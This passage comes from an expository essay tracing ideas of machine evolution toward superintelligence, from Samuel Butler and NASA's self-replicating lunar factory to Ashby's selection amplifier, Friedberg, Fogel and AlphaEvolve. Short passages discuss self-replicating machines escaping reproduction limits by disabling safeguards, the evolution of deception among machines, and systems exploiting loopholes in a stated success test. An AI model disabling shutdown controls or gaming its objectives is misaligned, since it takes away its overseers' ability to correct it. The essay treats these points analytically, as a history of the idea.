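2. People's use of machines does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants.
3. Machines are improving far faster than living things.
4. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves and act by themselves, and this power will be to machines what intellect has been to humanity.
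5. People can't expect a comparable improvement in their own powers.
6. So machines will eventually be superior to people.

Butler supports the third premise by comparing timescales. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, notes how far machines have come in the last thousand, and asks what they will become if the world lasts another twenty million. This shows that there is plenty of time, but not that machines are heading towards intelligence. His favourite example, the watch, is smaller and finer than the bulky thirteenth-century clocks it descends from, but no nearer to thinking.

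The fourth premise is weaker. The governor on a steam engine keeps the speed steady with two spinning weights, but adding more governors wouldn't produce a mind. Butler needed a reason to think self-regulation leads to intellect, but he gave only the analogy.

His second premise has held up better. If human use does the selecting, machines will acquire whatever abilities people find useful. Victorian customers wanted power and precision, but people now pay for intelligence too, so selection favors more intelligent machines, as Butler predicted. But people also design the new machines. Machines could therefore surpass their makers only if people can design something cleverer than themselves or if machines take over the designing, and Butler discusses neither possibility.

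The obvious objection in Samuel Butler's day was that machines don't reproduce. In 1863 he gave two inconsistent answers. He wrote that people would always make the new machines, but also that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". By 1872 he had a better reply. He argued that machines already have a reproductive system and that people are part of it, just as the bumblebee is part of red clover's. Red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system.

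Later writers made the same reply. In a 1933 story by Laurence Manning, alien robots are amused that humans think they are the masters of machines that evolve while "human doing all work". The NASA team repeated a joke about an extraterrestrial biologist who studies Los Angeles and concludes that cars are the dominant form of life and that humans are their detachable brains and reproductive organs.

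Butler was right that a lineage can evolve with another species' help, as clover does with the help of bees. But people, unlike bees, can decide to stop helping, and they stop making machines they no longer want. Butler argued that people had become too dependent on machines to stop. He urged them to destroy every machine, and said that if they couldn't, they were already enslaved. People may be too dependent to give up machinery as a whole, but they can plainly give up particular kinds, which disappear whenever buyers lose interest. Butler's route could therefore lead to machines that are more intelligent than people but still depend on them to reproduce. A machine can also multiply enormously with human help without becoming intelligent, as cars have.

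### Offspring by design

Fiction writers then imagined machines that did without human helpers. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of the subject, describes "Automata" (1929), by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, as perhaps the first story of this kind in an American magazine. Its machines no longer need people to service them. They reproduce, and later they design their own offspring. Humanity dies out, and the story suggests that only a war that destroyed the world's machinery could have prevented this.

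In John Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), humans and intelligent machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a superintelligent machine to resist the attack, which leads to further rounds of still more sophisticated machines. The last of these defeats the invaders, but by then no humans are left. In Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a humanlike race builds a thinking machine and tells it to make better versions of itself.

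Campbell's title is misleading, because the story involves no selection. The machines improve "overnight", as a character puts it, because they are good designers from the start, not because they produce a thousand variants and keep the best one. As Chalmers noted, the story anticipates Good's loop. Like Good's loop, it leaves open how machines could become that intelligent in the first place.

In Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an inventor releases a small self-reproducing robot crab on a desert island and leaves metal around for it to feed on. He expects competition among its descendants to produce better weapons. An arms race does develop, but selection favors crabs that are good at getting metal, and in the end a large crab kills him for the metal in his false teeth.

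### Artificial plants and a factory on the Moon

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the American mathematician Edward Moore was the first person known to have suggested a practical use for self-reproducing machines. Few people outside von Neumann's audiences had heard of such machines until Scientific American published an article about them in 1955. A year later, in the same magazine, Moore (1956) proposed an "artificial living plant". It would take its raw materials from the air, water and soil, and use sunlight to refine them, make them into parts and assemble a duplicate of itself. Moore thought the seashore would suit a first model, because seawater contains magnesium, chlorine, sodium and many other elements. People would harvest the machines for the materials in them.

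Moore's machines would be farmed like crops, and a farmer only needs a crop to get better at yielding what he wants. The machines could spread along every coast without any of them becoming cleverer. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the choice of product also needs thought. Machines that extracted gold would soon produce so much that gold lost most of its value, so fresh water would be a better product.

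The NASA team's designs were far more detailed. In one, a 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon, and over a year robots unpack it into a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across. Five paving robots melt the soil into slabs of basalt to make a floor. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry soil to chemical plants, which extract the useful elements. Furnaces, moulds and lasers turn these into parts, which assembly robots put together. A canopy of solar cells a few metres overhead provides the power.

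The team assumed that the seed would weigh 100 tons and replicate in one year, then checked whether these figures were plausible. A hundred tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could deliver to the Moon, and a year seemed a reasonable replication time. Their estimates for the separate subsystems give a total mass of 63–146 tons and a power demand of 0.47–11.5 megawatts. The mass range includes the assumed 100 tons but is too wide to confirm it. The team called the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle.

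The factory must also achieve "closure", which means that it can make everything it consists of. Suppose a designer starts with a list of parts, and making each one requires on average *m* further kinds of part that are not yet on the list. Those require further kinds in turn, so the list grows by a factor of

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + …

If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't fully replicate. If *m* is less than 1, the final list is 1/(1 − *m*) times as long as the original, which is twice as long at *m* = 0.5 and ten times as long at *m* = 0.9. Human industry as a whole achieves closure, since it makes all its own machines, but the NASA team did not know how small a closed system could be.

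No one had shown that a 100-ton factory could make all of its own parts. Earlier studies of space manufacturing, which did not involve replication, had concluded that a plant could supply 90 to 96 per cent of its own needs. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent were "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which would have to come from Earth. Each copy of a 100-ton factory would therefore need 4 to 10 tons of imports, and a thousand copies would need 4,000 to 10,000 tons, or 40 to 100 times the mass of the original seed. If the number of factories on the Moon doubled every year, shipments from Earth would have to double every year too.

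The team thought full closure was possible in principle. They calculated that their design, which uses only 18 chemical elements, could obtain all of them by processing 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would have to process nearly 3,000 kilograms. Either factory could reach 90 per cent closure with 14 kilograms or less, so most of the processing is for the last 10 per cent.

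To develop the technology, the team proposed starting with a robot arm that builds a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts. The duplicate would then have to build another, which they called the fertility test. Later versions would build copies from metal bars and sheets, and finally from raw soil.

### One factory, ten doublings

Suppose a factory copies itself once a year, and every copy does the same. The number of factories doubles each year, so after ten years there are 1,024. Together they can produce 1,024 times as much as the first factory, but none of them is more intelligent than the first.

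The NASA team's table reaches 1,024 factories one year later, because it allows a year for setting up the seed. The team's most striking figure, that output could reach about a million tons a year within ten years, depends on faster growth. If all the factories work together on one copy at a time, a thousand of them finish the next one in a thousandth of a year, and it starts helping at once. The number of factories then grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 2, like money earning continuously compounded interest. The table counts each of those ten working years as two calendar years.

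Long doubling sequences are easy to get wrong. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes "auxons", robots that would use desert soil to build copies of themselves and the solar panels that power them. A colony the size of a football field would double every six months and could supposedly cover the continent in ten years. But if "size" means area, the twenty doublings in ten years would cover only about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the area of Delaware. Covering North America would take about 32 doublings, or 16 years.

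A thousand factories do have a thousand times the computing power of one. The NASA team calculated that after a thousandfold expansion the computers would have a total memory of 272,000 gigabits, or 34 terabytes. People have improved the design of memory so much since the study that this now fits on one or two hard disks. Replication can multiply the intelligence a design already has, and it may provide hardware for something better, but the better design has to come from somewhere else.

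Superintelligence could come from selection, if the self-reproducing factories varied and the more intelligent ones left more copies. It could also come from design, whether by people or by the factories' own computers. Without selection or design, the factories can keep doubling in number until they fill the Moon and still not lead to superintelligence.

### Generations, parts and pressures

Selection would act over very few generations during this growth. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that about three billion seed factories would cover the Moon's surface, and one factory would have that many descendants after 32 doublings. By comparison, the human lineage has passed through roughly a quarter of a million generations since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. Evolution could continue once the Moon was full, as new factories replaced old ones, but at one generation a year it would take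 roughly a quarter of a million years to go through as many generations as the human lineage has.

A population of billions helps the evolutionary route because it can test billions of variants in each generation, but only if there are variants to test. Engineers can remove nearly all accidental changes from a digital description by keeping spare copies and comparing them. The changes that remain are rarely useful. In 1958 Homer Jacobson described a self-reproducing model railway, in which a "head" car and a "tail" car find matching cars on the track and shunt them onto a siding to make another pair. Futility Closet's *The Modern Prometheus* (2014) quotes him as writing that the process continues until parts or sidings run out or a mistake occurs, and that such a "mutation" is usually fatal.

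A better approach is to shorten the generations or avoid relying on accidents. Selection can run much faster on programs inside a computer than on 100-ton factories. People can also choose which machines to copy, as breeders do, or design the changes themselves. Butler's machines improved quickly for this reason. But each of these remedies relies less on natural selection among physical machines.

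The shortage of parts has a more mixed effect. It slows replication, but it also makes selection stricter, because when parts are plentiful, all variants can keep multiplying. The British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined self-reproducing space colonies in 1929, and expected them to compete for sunlight and meteoric material as they multiplied. He thought this pressure would eventually drive some of them out of the solar system. But the microelectronics in the factory's computers would be among the hardest parts for it to make, and a population that imports its chips can become only as intelligent as its suppliers allow, however long it evolves.

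The most serious difficulty is that intelligence does not necessarily help a machine reproduce, as with a theorem-proving D in von Neumann's scheme. The NASA team gave the example of a factory that begins to neglect its other work and concentrate on copying itself. Its offspring inherit the trait and may soon dominate the population. The team also quoted a writer named Wesley, who claimed in 1974 that machines would drive carbon-based life to extinction. Wesley said machines had evolved towards greater total mass, efficiency, rates of reproduction, variety, mobility and lifespan, but did not list intelligence among these trends.

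The NASA team described a process that might favour intelligence in self-reproducing machines. If some machines happen to repair their own line and dismantle others, they will leave more copies, so this preference will spread. Other machines can then benefit from imitating the signals by which relatives recognise each other, because impostors get repaired too. Machines that detect impostors do better still, which favours more skilful deception. If machines live long enough to meet repeatedly, they may also gain by helping strangers who later help them, which requires remembering who helped and judging who is likely to do so in future. The team noted that some evolutionary biologists credit this kind of social competition with the growth of the human brain over a few million years.

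Social competition is the best available reason to expect intelligence from a population of replicators, but it requires machines that depend on one another, recognise individuals and have opportunities to deceive. Factory owners would try to prevent these conditions, for instance by giving each machine a coded identity that is hard to forge. A better code might also take fewer resources than a better mind as a defence against impostors. Social competition can't be enough by itself, since most social animals have not evolved anything like human intelligence.

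Owners could also limit reproduction. The NASA team suggested instructions that stop reproduction after a set number of copies, and a remote signal that cuts the power. They concluded that a machine would need at least four abilities to discover and disable such a safeguard: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. These are close to the abilities a machine would need to design improved offspring, so a line of factories that could escape its limits might also be able to improve itself without waiting for selection.

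### Moravec's descendants

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this kind of self-improvement would complete a process that human culture had begun. In *Mind Children* (1988), he borrowed an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals. In this hypothesis, the crystals came to use carbon compounds, which eventually reproduced without them. Moravec argued that a second takeover is in progress. Much of what people pass on to their children is now knowledge rather than genes, and machines hold and process an increasing share of it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, he argued, culture will no longer need human biology. He expected machines to match human complexity within a century and then exceed it, and he thought we should regard them as our descendants.

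In Moravec's account, machines inherit human knowledge directly, so they don't have to repeat the long evolution that produced it. They can also pass on what they learn. The NASA team similarly noted that an animal can't pass information directly from its brain to its DNA, but a factory's computer can read and change the instructions for building its offspring. McCulloch had not explained how a lesson could get from a machine to its tape, but a machine that stores both its lessons and its building instructions as data can copy the lessons into the instructions.

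The machine takeover Moravec describes is complete only when machines can improve themselves, and people have to bring them to that point. Reproduction makes the descendants independent, but he expected their intelligence to come from robotics research and faster computers.

### The industrial explosion

Recent writers on AI have returned to self-reproducing machinery with the idea of an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, set out the idea in 2025. Like Moravec, they expect machine intelligence to come first. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can already do the mental work that people do, but assumes no new technology and no recursive self-improvement. He asks how fast an economy without human labour could grow under these conditions.

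Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment and buildings it held. He treats workers as another product that the economy can manufacture, in the form of robots and chips. He then applies von Neumann's method for finding the maximum rate at which such an economy can expand. He finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included.

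This matches the NASA team's replication time of one year, but the NASA team assumed that figure, whereas Binder calculated his from records of real industries. Binder's replicator is also much larger. No single robot or factory in it copies itself, and only the system as a whole achieves closure. *Toward deep automation* similarly rejects the picture of factories full of humanoid robots building things with their hands. Butler also thought of machines as reproducing through other machines of different kinds.

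Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, reinvesting much more would be profitable. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of workers earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

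Binder answers several objections. Raw materials matter less than one might expect, because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output. Cheap oil would run short, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people would move over from the other nineteen. This last reply would be weaker if the remaining task required a rare skill, since fewer people could switch to it. The whole calculation also depends on its starting assumption, since machines that can do only most of a job may still need a person beside them.

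In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then autonomous replicators emerge, and finally manufacturing reaches the scale of atoms. They consider the case for doubling times as short as a week. Such a rate couldn't last long on Earth. Humanity's energy use equals about 1/9,000 of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the planet, so if energy use grew in step with output, 13 weekly doublings, or three months of growth, would require all of that sunlight.

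Davidson and MacAskill also think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. In an economy that builds its own workers, more output clearly means more capacity to produce, but this is growth in industrial capacity rather than intelligence. After ten doublings, Binder's economy would have about a thousand times as many robots and chips, all still built to 2017 designs. Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones and would invent new methods. If they also used the extra chips to develop better AI, the industrial explosion would supply the equipment that Good's machines need to build their successors, and the increase in intelligence would come from AI research.

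Robot production is still at an early stage. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, but most industrial robots repeat motions that people have programmed. Binder puts the output of autonomous robots at "near zero today", but thinks it could reach tens of millions of units within a few years of human-level AI. Prices are already falling to the level his argument requires. China's Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Japan's FANUC has a "dark factory" in which robots build robots, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots*. It still relies on other companies for chips and raw materials, and no factory yet builds its own replacement from ore.

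## Selecting answers and programs that nobody designed

Natural selection among self-reproducing factories favours whatever helps them reproduce, which may not be intelligence. W. Ross Ashby wanted machines that instead select for a condition their designer has chosen. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), he argued that such a machine could solve problems beyond its designer's intellect, and that people could start building one straight away. He was thinking mainly of social and economic problems, because "we have built a civilization beyond our understanding".

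Ashby saw little hope in breeding cleverer people and looked to engines for a model. A workman supplies about a tenth of a horsepower with his own muscles but may have a thousand horsepower at his disposal. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, Ashby wrote, would give its user an IQ of a million. IQ scores only place people relative to one another, so the figure means very little, but his argument doesn't depend on it:

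1. Solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of possibilities.
2. Random sources supply possibilities cheaply.
3. A designer can build a device to do the selecting, and the device can select from a far larger set than the designer did in building it.
4. So a machine can be more selective than its designer.
5. So a machine can solve problems that its designer can't.

To support the first two premises, Ashby imagined a child who doodles the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. It has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. Molecules in the air turn left or right as they collide, and he calculated that the turns in one cubic centimetre produce this binary sequence more than 100,000 times a second. The child is not a mathematician, because he would just as readily write that the sum is 2. With experience he becomes more selective and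 stops writing the false versions, so he produces less. Ashby thought people were wrong to admire geniuses for producing new ideas, since a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can do so endlessly and the hard part is rejecting the bad ones.

Producing strings at random takes little work, but selecting from them takes a lot, because something has to reject the roughly 10²² other strings of the same length that the air produces for every correct copy of the equation.

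### How a designer can select the selector

Ashby rejected the objection that a machine can do no more than its designer can because it selects only what he made it select. He compared this to a medieval engineer who understands levers and pulleys and concludes that no machine worked by a man can put out more work than the man puts in. Yet one stoker can keep a whole factory running, because the coal he lifts into the furnace releases far more energy when it burns than he used to lift it, and this energy makes the steam that turns the wheels. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when it burns.

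Selection can also happen in two stages. Ashby supposes that he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, and his secretary then picks Green's number from the 50,000 in the telephone directory. A choice among *N* possibilities amounts to log₂ *N* bits, so Ashby's one-bit choice has led to a choice of about 15.6 bits. A selection amplifier is a device that selects over a wider range of possibilities than its designer did in building it.

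The example shows that amplification is possible but can be unimpressive. The secretary doesn't find a better plumber than Ashby had in mind, and whoever compiled and alphabetized the directory did most of the work. Ashby also mentions a gardener who chooses a sieve, which then separates stones from soil. If the gardener has four sieves, choosing one takes two bits of selection, while the sieve accepts or rejects thousands of stones. By Ashby's measure the sieve is far more selective than the secretary, but nobody would call it intelligent. The number of bits depends on how many possibilities a selection rules out, not on how hard it was to tell the good ones from the bad.

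A selection amplifier needs something to draw on. In 1952 Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. The editorial introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that reprints his papers, summarises his answer: a machine can show more design than its designer put into it if it can use information from its own experience. A program that changes its play after each defeat draws on games its designer never saw. The introduction adds that computers do beat their programmers, and that one had just defeated the world backgammon champion.

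### The homeostat

Ashby already had a small working example, the homeostat. It consists of four boxes of electrical components that act on one another through feedback, and it is meant to keep four needles steady at their central positions. If someone rearranges the connections and the needles swing away, another part of the machine changes the settings inside the boxes, trying one combination after another until the needles settle. It draws these from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. Ashby specified the goal and supplied the random settings without working out which combinations would restore stability, and left that selection to the machine.

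Ashby proposed the same arrangement for a national economy. The designer chooses the conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. The machine then keeps disturbing the economy until all the conditions hold. Ashby proved that if such a system settles permanently, it does so in a state that meets the conditions, but he did not prove that it will settle.

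People would also have to live through every failed trial. Ashby proposed searching in a model instead, wherever one is available. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams, for example, found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, when a search of the sky by telescope might have taken a lifetime. But somebody has to build a model of an economy, and it is useful only if what works in the model also works in the economy.

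### How long the search takes

Ashby spent half of his paper on the objection that the search would take too long. If an answer has 1,000 components and each can take 100 values, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, combinations. Testing them all at one a second would take about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years. A machine that made a million tests every microsecond would need about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. But if the machine can settle each component separately, it needs only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 tests, which take about 28 hours at one a second.

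He also calculated that picking out one combination from 10²⁰⁰⁰ takes at least 6,644 yes-or-no answers, because each answer can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities. These answers correspond to the stoker's coal because they carry information about the problem into the machine.

Most problems fall between Ashby's two extremes. Suppose the 1,000 components come in groups of *g*, and the machine must settle the members of each group together but can deal with each group separately. It then needs (1,000/*g*) × 100*ᵍ* tests.

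| Components settled together | Tests | Time at one a second | Time at a million a microsecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 28 hours | 0.1 microseconds |
| 2 | 5 million | 58 days | 5 microseconds |
| 5 | 2 trillion | 63,000 years | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 10²² | 3 × 10¹⁴ years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years | 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years |

A machine a trillion times faster can handle groups only about six components larger, so the outcome depends much more on how the problem divides up than on the machine's speed.

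Ashby exaggerated the difficulty in another of his examples. He assumed ten men on each side of a chessboard, each able to move to about six squares, and counted 6¹⁰ possibilities for every turn. At a million positions a second, looking two moves ahead for both sides would then take nearly a billion billion years. But 6¹⁰ is the count if all ten men move at once, and a player moves only one man per turn. There are therefore about 60 possibilities per turn and 60⁴, or roughly 13 million, over the four turns, which the machine could examine in about 13 seconds.

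### Whether real problems divide up

Ashby gave reasons to expect that social and economic problems divide into manageable parts. One part of a system may influence another without being influenced in return. Many quantities stay constant for long periods, during which the machine can ignore their links to everything else. He also cited Claude Shannon's work on electrical switching. Circuits that could carry out every possible function would need a ridiculous number of components, but the functions that engineers want have hidden simplicities. Ashby admitted that nobody had adequately explored whether economies have similar simplicities.

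In his own example, he imagined asking the machine for the best ratio of coal to oil production, the right annual investment in heavy industry and the right gap between skilled and unskilled wages. The right investment surely depends on fuel prices and wages, so the machine would have to settle all three together, probably along with many other quantities. If even ten such quantities are tightly linked, the search would take centuries on a very fast machine, according to the table.

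Ashby had another argument that doesn't require the parts to be independent. In many problems, a small change to the answer changes its quality only slightly. A designer can then improve an aircraft wing step by step, keeping each change that helps, without looking at most of the possible wings. Ashby noted that chess is harder because moving a rook by one square can turn a good position into a lost one. He thought evolution would have been far slower if nature were like chess.

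Both shortcuts need a test that can detect partial success. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. The dials of an ordinary lock are just as independent, but the lock gives no sign until all four are right, so the thief may have to try all 10,000 combinations.

### Who decides what counts as success

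In Ashby's scheme, people supply the test, and the machine accepts the first state that passes, whether or not it is what they wanted. A government could meet the £500 condition by letting prices rise a hundredfold, so that every family had £500 but could not live on it. A more careful designer would specify income after inflation, but would then have to anticipate other loopholes. The homeostat avoids this problem because people only want it to keep its needles in the middle.

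A selection amplifier can therefore find answers that people couldn't, but only if someone can say in advance how to recognise them. This is easy for a mathematical proof, since a computer can check each step even if no human could have discovered the proof. It is much harder for a policy whose effects take thirty years to appear.

Designers could use a separate amplifier for each problem, but a superintelligence is a single system that excels in virtually every domain. They might search for such a program if they had a test that rewarded general ability at every stage and couldn't be passed with narrow tricks. Such tests would be slow. If judging one candidate took a day, judging a million in turn would take 2,700 years, or just under three years with a thousand tests running in parallel.

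### Evolving programs: Turing and Friedberg

Alan Turing connected search, evolution and intelligence before Ashby did. In a 1948 report on intelligent machinery, he described a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. He thought the success of this search gave some support to the idea that intellectual activity consists mainly of search, which is close to Ashby's first premise.

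In 1950, discussing how to find a good child machine, Turing called the survival of the fittest a slow method for measuring advantages. An experimenter who judged the machines himself should be faster. Instead of waiting for lucky accidents, he could trace the cause of a weakness and think of a change to cure it, though he would then be doing much of the designing.

R. M. Friedberg tried to evolve programs with no such help on an IBM 704 computer in the summer of 1957. He told The Harvard Crimson that people who want machines to translate languages or practise a profession must either reduce these activities to an exact science or develop machines that don't need exact instructions.

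Friedberg simulated a very simple computer, "Herman", whose programs had 64 instructions. A "learner" filled the 64 places more or less at random, and a "teacher" ran the program and reported whether it had succeeded. Each success made every instruction in the program more likely to appear in the same place later. In one task, the program had to read two binary digits and write a 1 only if both were 1s.

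The machine solved the task, but it took about a thousand times as long as blind guessing would have. It gave credit to single instructions, although a program works only when several of them fit together. An instruction that fetches a digit is useless unless a later one uses it. Instructions that contributed nothing also got credit for every success. The machine also tended to change one instruction at a time. If a program is hopeless, nearly all programs that differ from it by one instruction are hopeless too, so small changes kept the machine among failing programs that a fresh guess would have escaped.

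*Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports that Friedberg's method made several hundred thousand errors before its first success, on one of the simplest tasks he could imagine. A task combining two of that difficulty would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing. By the same arithmetic Ashby used, if each task takes 300,000 attempts, doing them separately takes 600,000, but finding a program that must get both right before it receives any credit takes 90 billion.

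In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) reported on improved versions. They compared machines that graded individual instructions with machines that didn't, and concluded that grading can help, though even the improved machines were slightly slower than blind guessing. They had more success when they divided a problem into parts and dealt with the parts in order of difficulty. Friedberg said the early results left him as far from his ultimate goals as the first man to notice that paper sticks to a comb was from discovering radio.

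### Fogel's evolving predictors

The American engineer Lawrence Fogel chose an easier kind of program to evolve. According to Fogel, Angeline and Fogel, he and his colleagues first proposed evolutionary programming as an alternative way to create artificial intelligence. They argued in a 1966 book that intelligent behaviour requires predicting one's surroundings and acting suitably on those predictions, so they tried to evolve machines that predict.

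Each was a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a small number of internal states. When it reads a symbol, it outputs a symbol and moves to a new state, according to a fixed table. The experimenters showed a few machines a sequence of symbols and scored how well each predicted what came next. They kept the best three and made an altered copy of each, for instance by adding a state or changing a table entry. Then they scored all six and again kept the best three. After five rounds, the best machine predicted a symbol it had not yet seen, the sequence grew by one symbol, and the process continued.

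Finite-state machines suit evolution better than Friedberg's programs, because they still make predictions after nearly any alteration. Fogel's test, unlike Friedberg's, also gave credit for partial success, so a machine that was right 60 per cent of the time scored higher than one that was right 55 per cent of the time.

Even so, the results were modest. *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming* (Fogel and Fogel, 1986) describes attempts to evolve a predictor for the repeating pattern 101110011101. None of thirty earlier runs had produced a perfect one. After Fogel and Fogel made mutations more likely to add a state, five out of ten runs did, and a run tested about 3,240 offspring on average. Trying every binary pattern of that length would have taken a similar number of tests, since there are only 4,096. When noise changed one symbol in six, the best possible score was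 about 83 per cent, and the worst of ten runs was still no better than chance after 196 predictions.

Two of their findings bear on whether evolution could produce a powerful mind. First, as the machines grew, a smaller share of mutations improved them, so progress slowed. In Good's intelligence explosion, by contrast, each improvement makes the next one easier to find. The second finding concerns machines evolved to predict a sequence that begins 101001000, in which each run of zeros is longer than the last. A person sees the rule at once, but the machines drifted towards always predicting zero. That prediction is right more and more often as the ones become rarer, so selection did not push the machines towards finding the rule.

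Fogel and colleagues later let the way machines mutated evolve too. Each machine carried extra numbers that influenced how its offspring would mutate, and offspring inherited these numbers along with the machine's structure. On two simple prediction problems, this seemed to work better than fixed mutation rates. In this method evolution does improve its own process, but only by tuning a few settings that people had provided.

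### Language models as the source of variation

More recent systems use large language models to write the variants. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source example, names FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics, both from 2024, as pioneers. In the terms of Fogel's field, the models act as "mutation operators" on a population of programs. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it takes programs from a database and uses language models to modify them. It then compiles and scores the results, and returns only the best correct programs to the database. It also preserves some variety, for example by letting separate populations evolve on "islands", so that the descendants of one early success don't crowd out the rest.

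This removes the main weakness of Friedberg's machine. A language model has learned from a huge amount of human code which instructions belong together, so its changes usually make sense and can involve many lines at once. Ashby listed prior knowledge as one thing that shortens a search, but he expected it to narrow down randomly generated candidates. In a language model, prior knowledge shapes which candidates are generated, and much of the selection happened during training, before the search began.

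AlphaEvolve has produced new mathematics and faster software. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems, and The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms* reports that it matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. The margins were often small. For example, when packing 11 equal hexagons into a larger one, AlphaEvolve reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 3.943 to 3.931 by tilting the inner ones at various angles (Buntz, 2025, *Why Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve incremental math and server wins could signal future*). A Claude-based agent improved a 2011 record for packing 27 circles into a square by 0.023 per cent, according to Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026). Such records may already be close to the best possible,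 in which case no method could beat them by much.

Larger gains are possible where there is more room for improvement. In November 2026 DeepMind published quantum algorithms that teams of Gemini 4 agents had found. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that the agents cut the resources needed for a fusion research simulation by a factor of 11.8, and those needed for the arcsine, a common subroutine, by a factor of 290. No existing quantum computer can run these algorithms, so the agents had to prove that each one worked instead of testing it. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified every step. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) adds that Lean confirmed that each program stayed within its stated resource limits.

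Some of these systems come close to Ashby's idea of selecting the selector. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "search mode" in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a mathematical object, and scores each program by what it finds. People choose the scoring method, which is used to select a search program, and that program selects the answer. The language model takes a lot of compute to run, but a good search program can then examine huge numbers of candidates with little compute.

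Experience with these systems contradicts Ashby's premise that "nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas." *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that outside the most convenient problems, good ideas can be the bottleneck, and that a language model working only from what it already knows is unlikely to make substantial advances. Its system therefore researches the scientific literature before writing code. Random ideas are as easy to generate as Ashby said, but a search that has to test each idea needs ones with a reasonable chance of working.

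### What people still had to provide

To start AlphaEvolve on a problem, a programmer writes instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores the results. Writing the evaluator is often the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't known to state and adjusting the rewards that guided the system to valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted only by seeing results they didn't want, as Ashby's economic planner would have.

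People provide varying amounts of other help. Cognizant gave its agent no algorithm and little guidance beyond a benchmark. Infobae notes that the quantum researchers credited their results to their own knowledge of quantum algorithms and to how they organised the agents, whose teams met every four hours to compare ideas. But in both cases people chose the problem and decided what would count as better. Improvement is easy to measure in circle packing, because a short program can check that no circles overlap and add up their radii.

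Results were much less reliable when a language model did the checking. In December 2025 DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One part of the agent proposed solutions, another checked them for errors and a third revised them. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that only 6.5 per cent of the 200 answers that could be clearly judged were useful. Models have become much better at mathematics since then.

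AlphaEvolve has also improved the models that it runs on. It found a better way to break down the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, which cut training time by 1 per cent, according to The Decoder, and it sped up another important routine by as much as 32.5 per cent. These results feed back into the process, because faster training can lead to better models, which can then propose better programs. The effect is small, though, since a 1 per cent cut shortens a 100-day training run by one day.

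## Teaching a machine and making it larger

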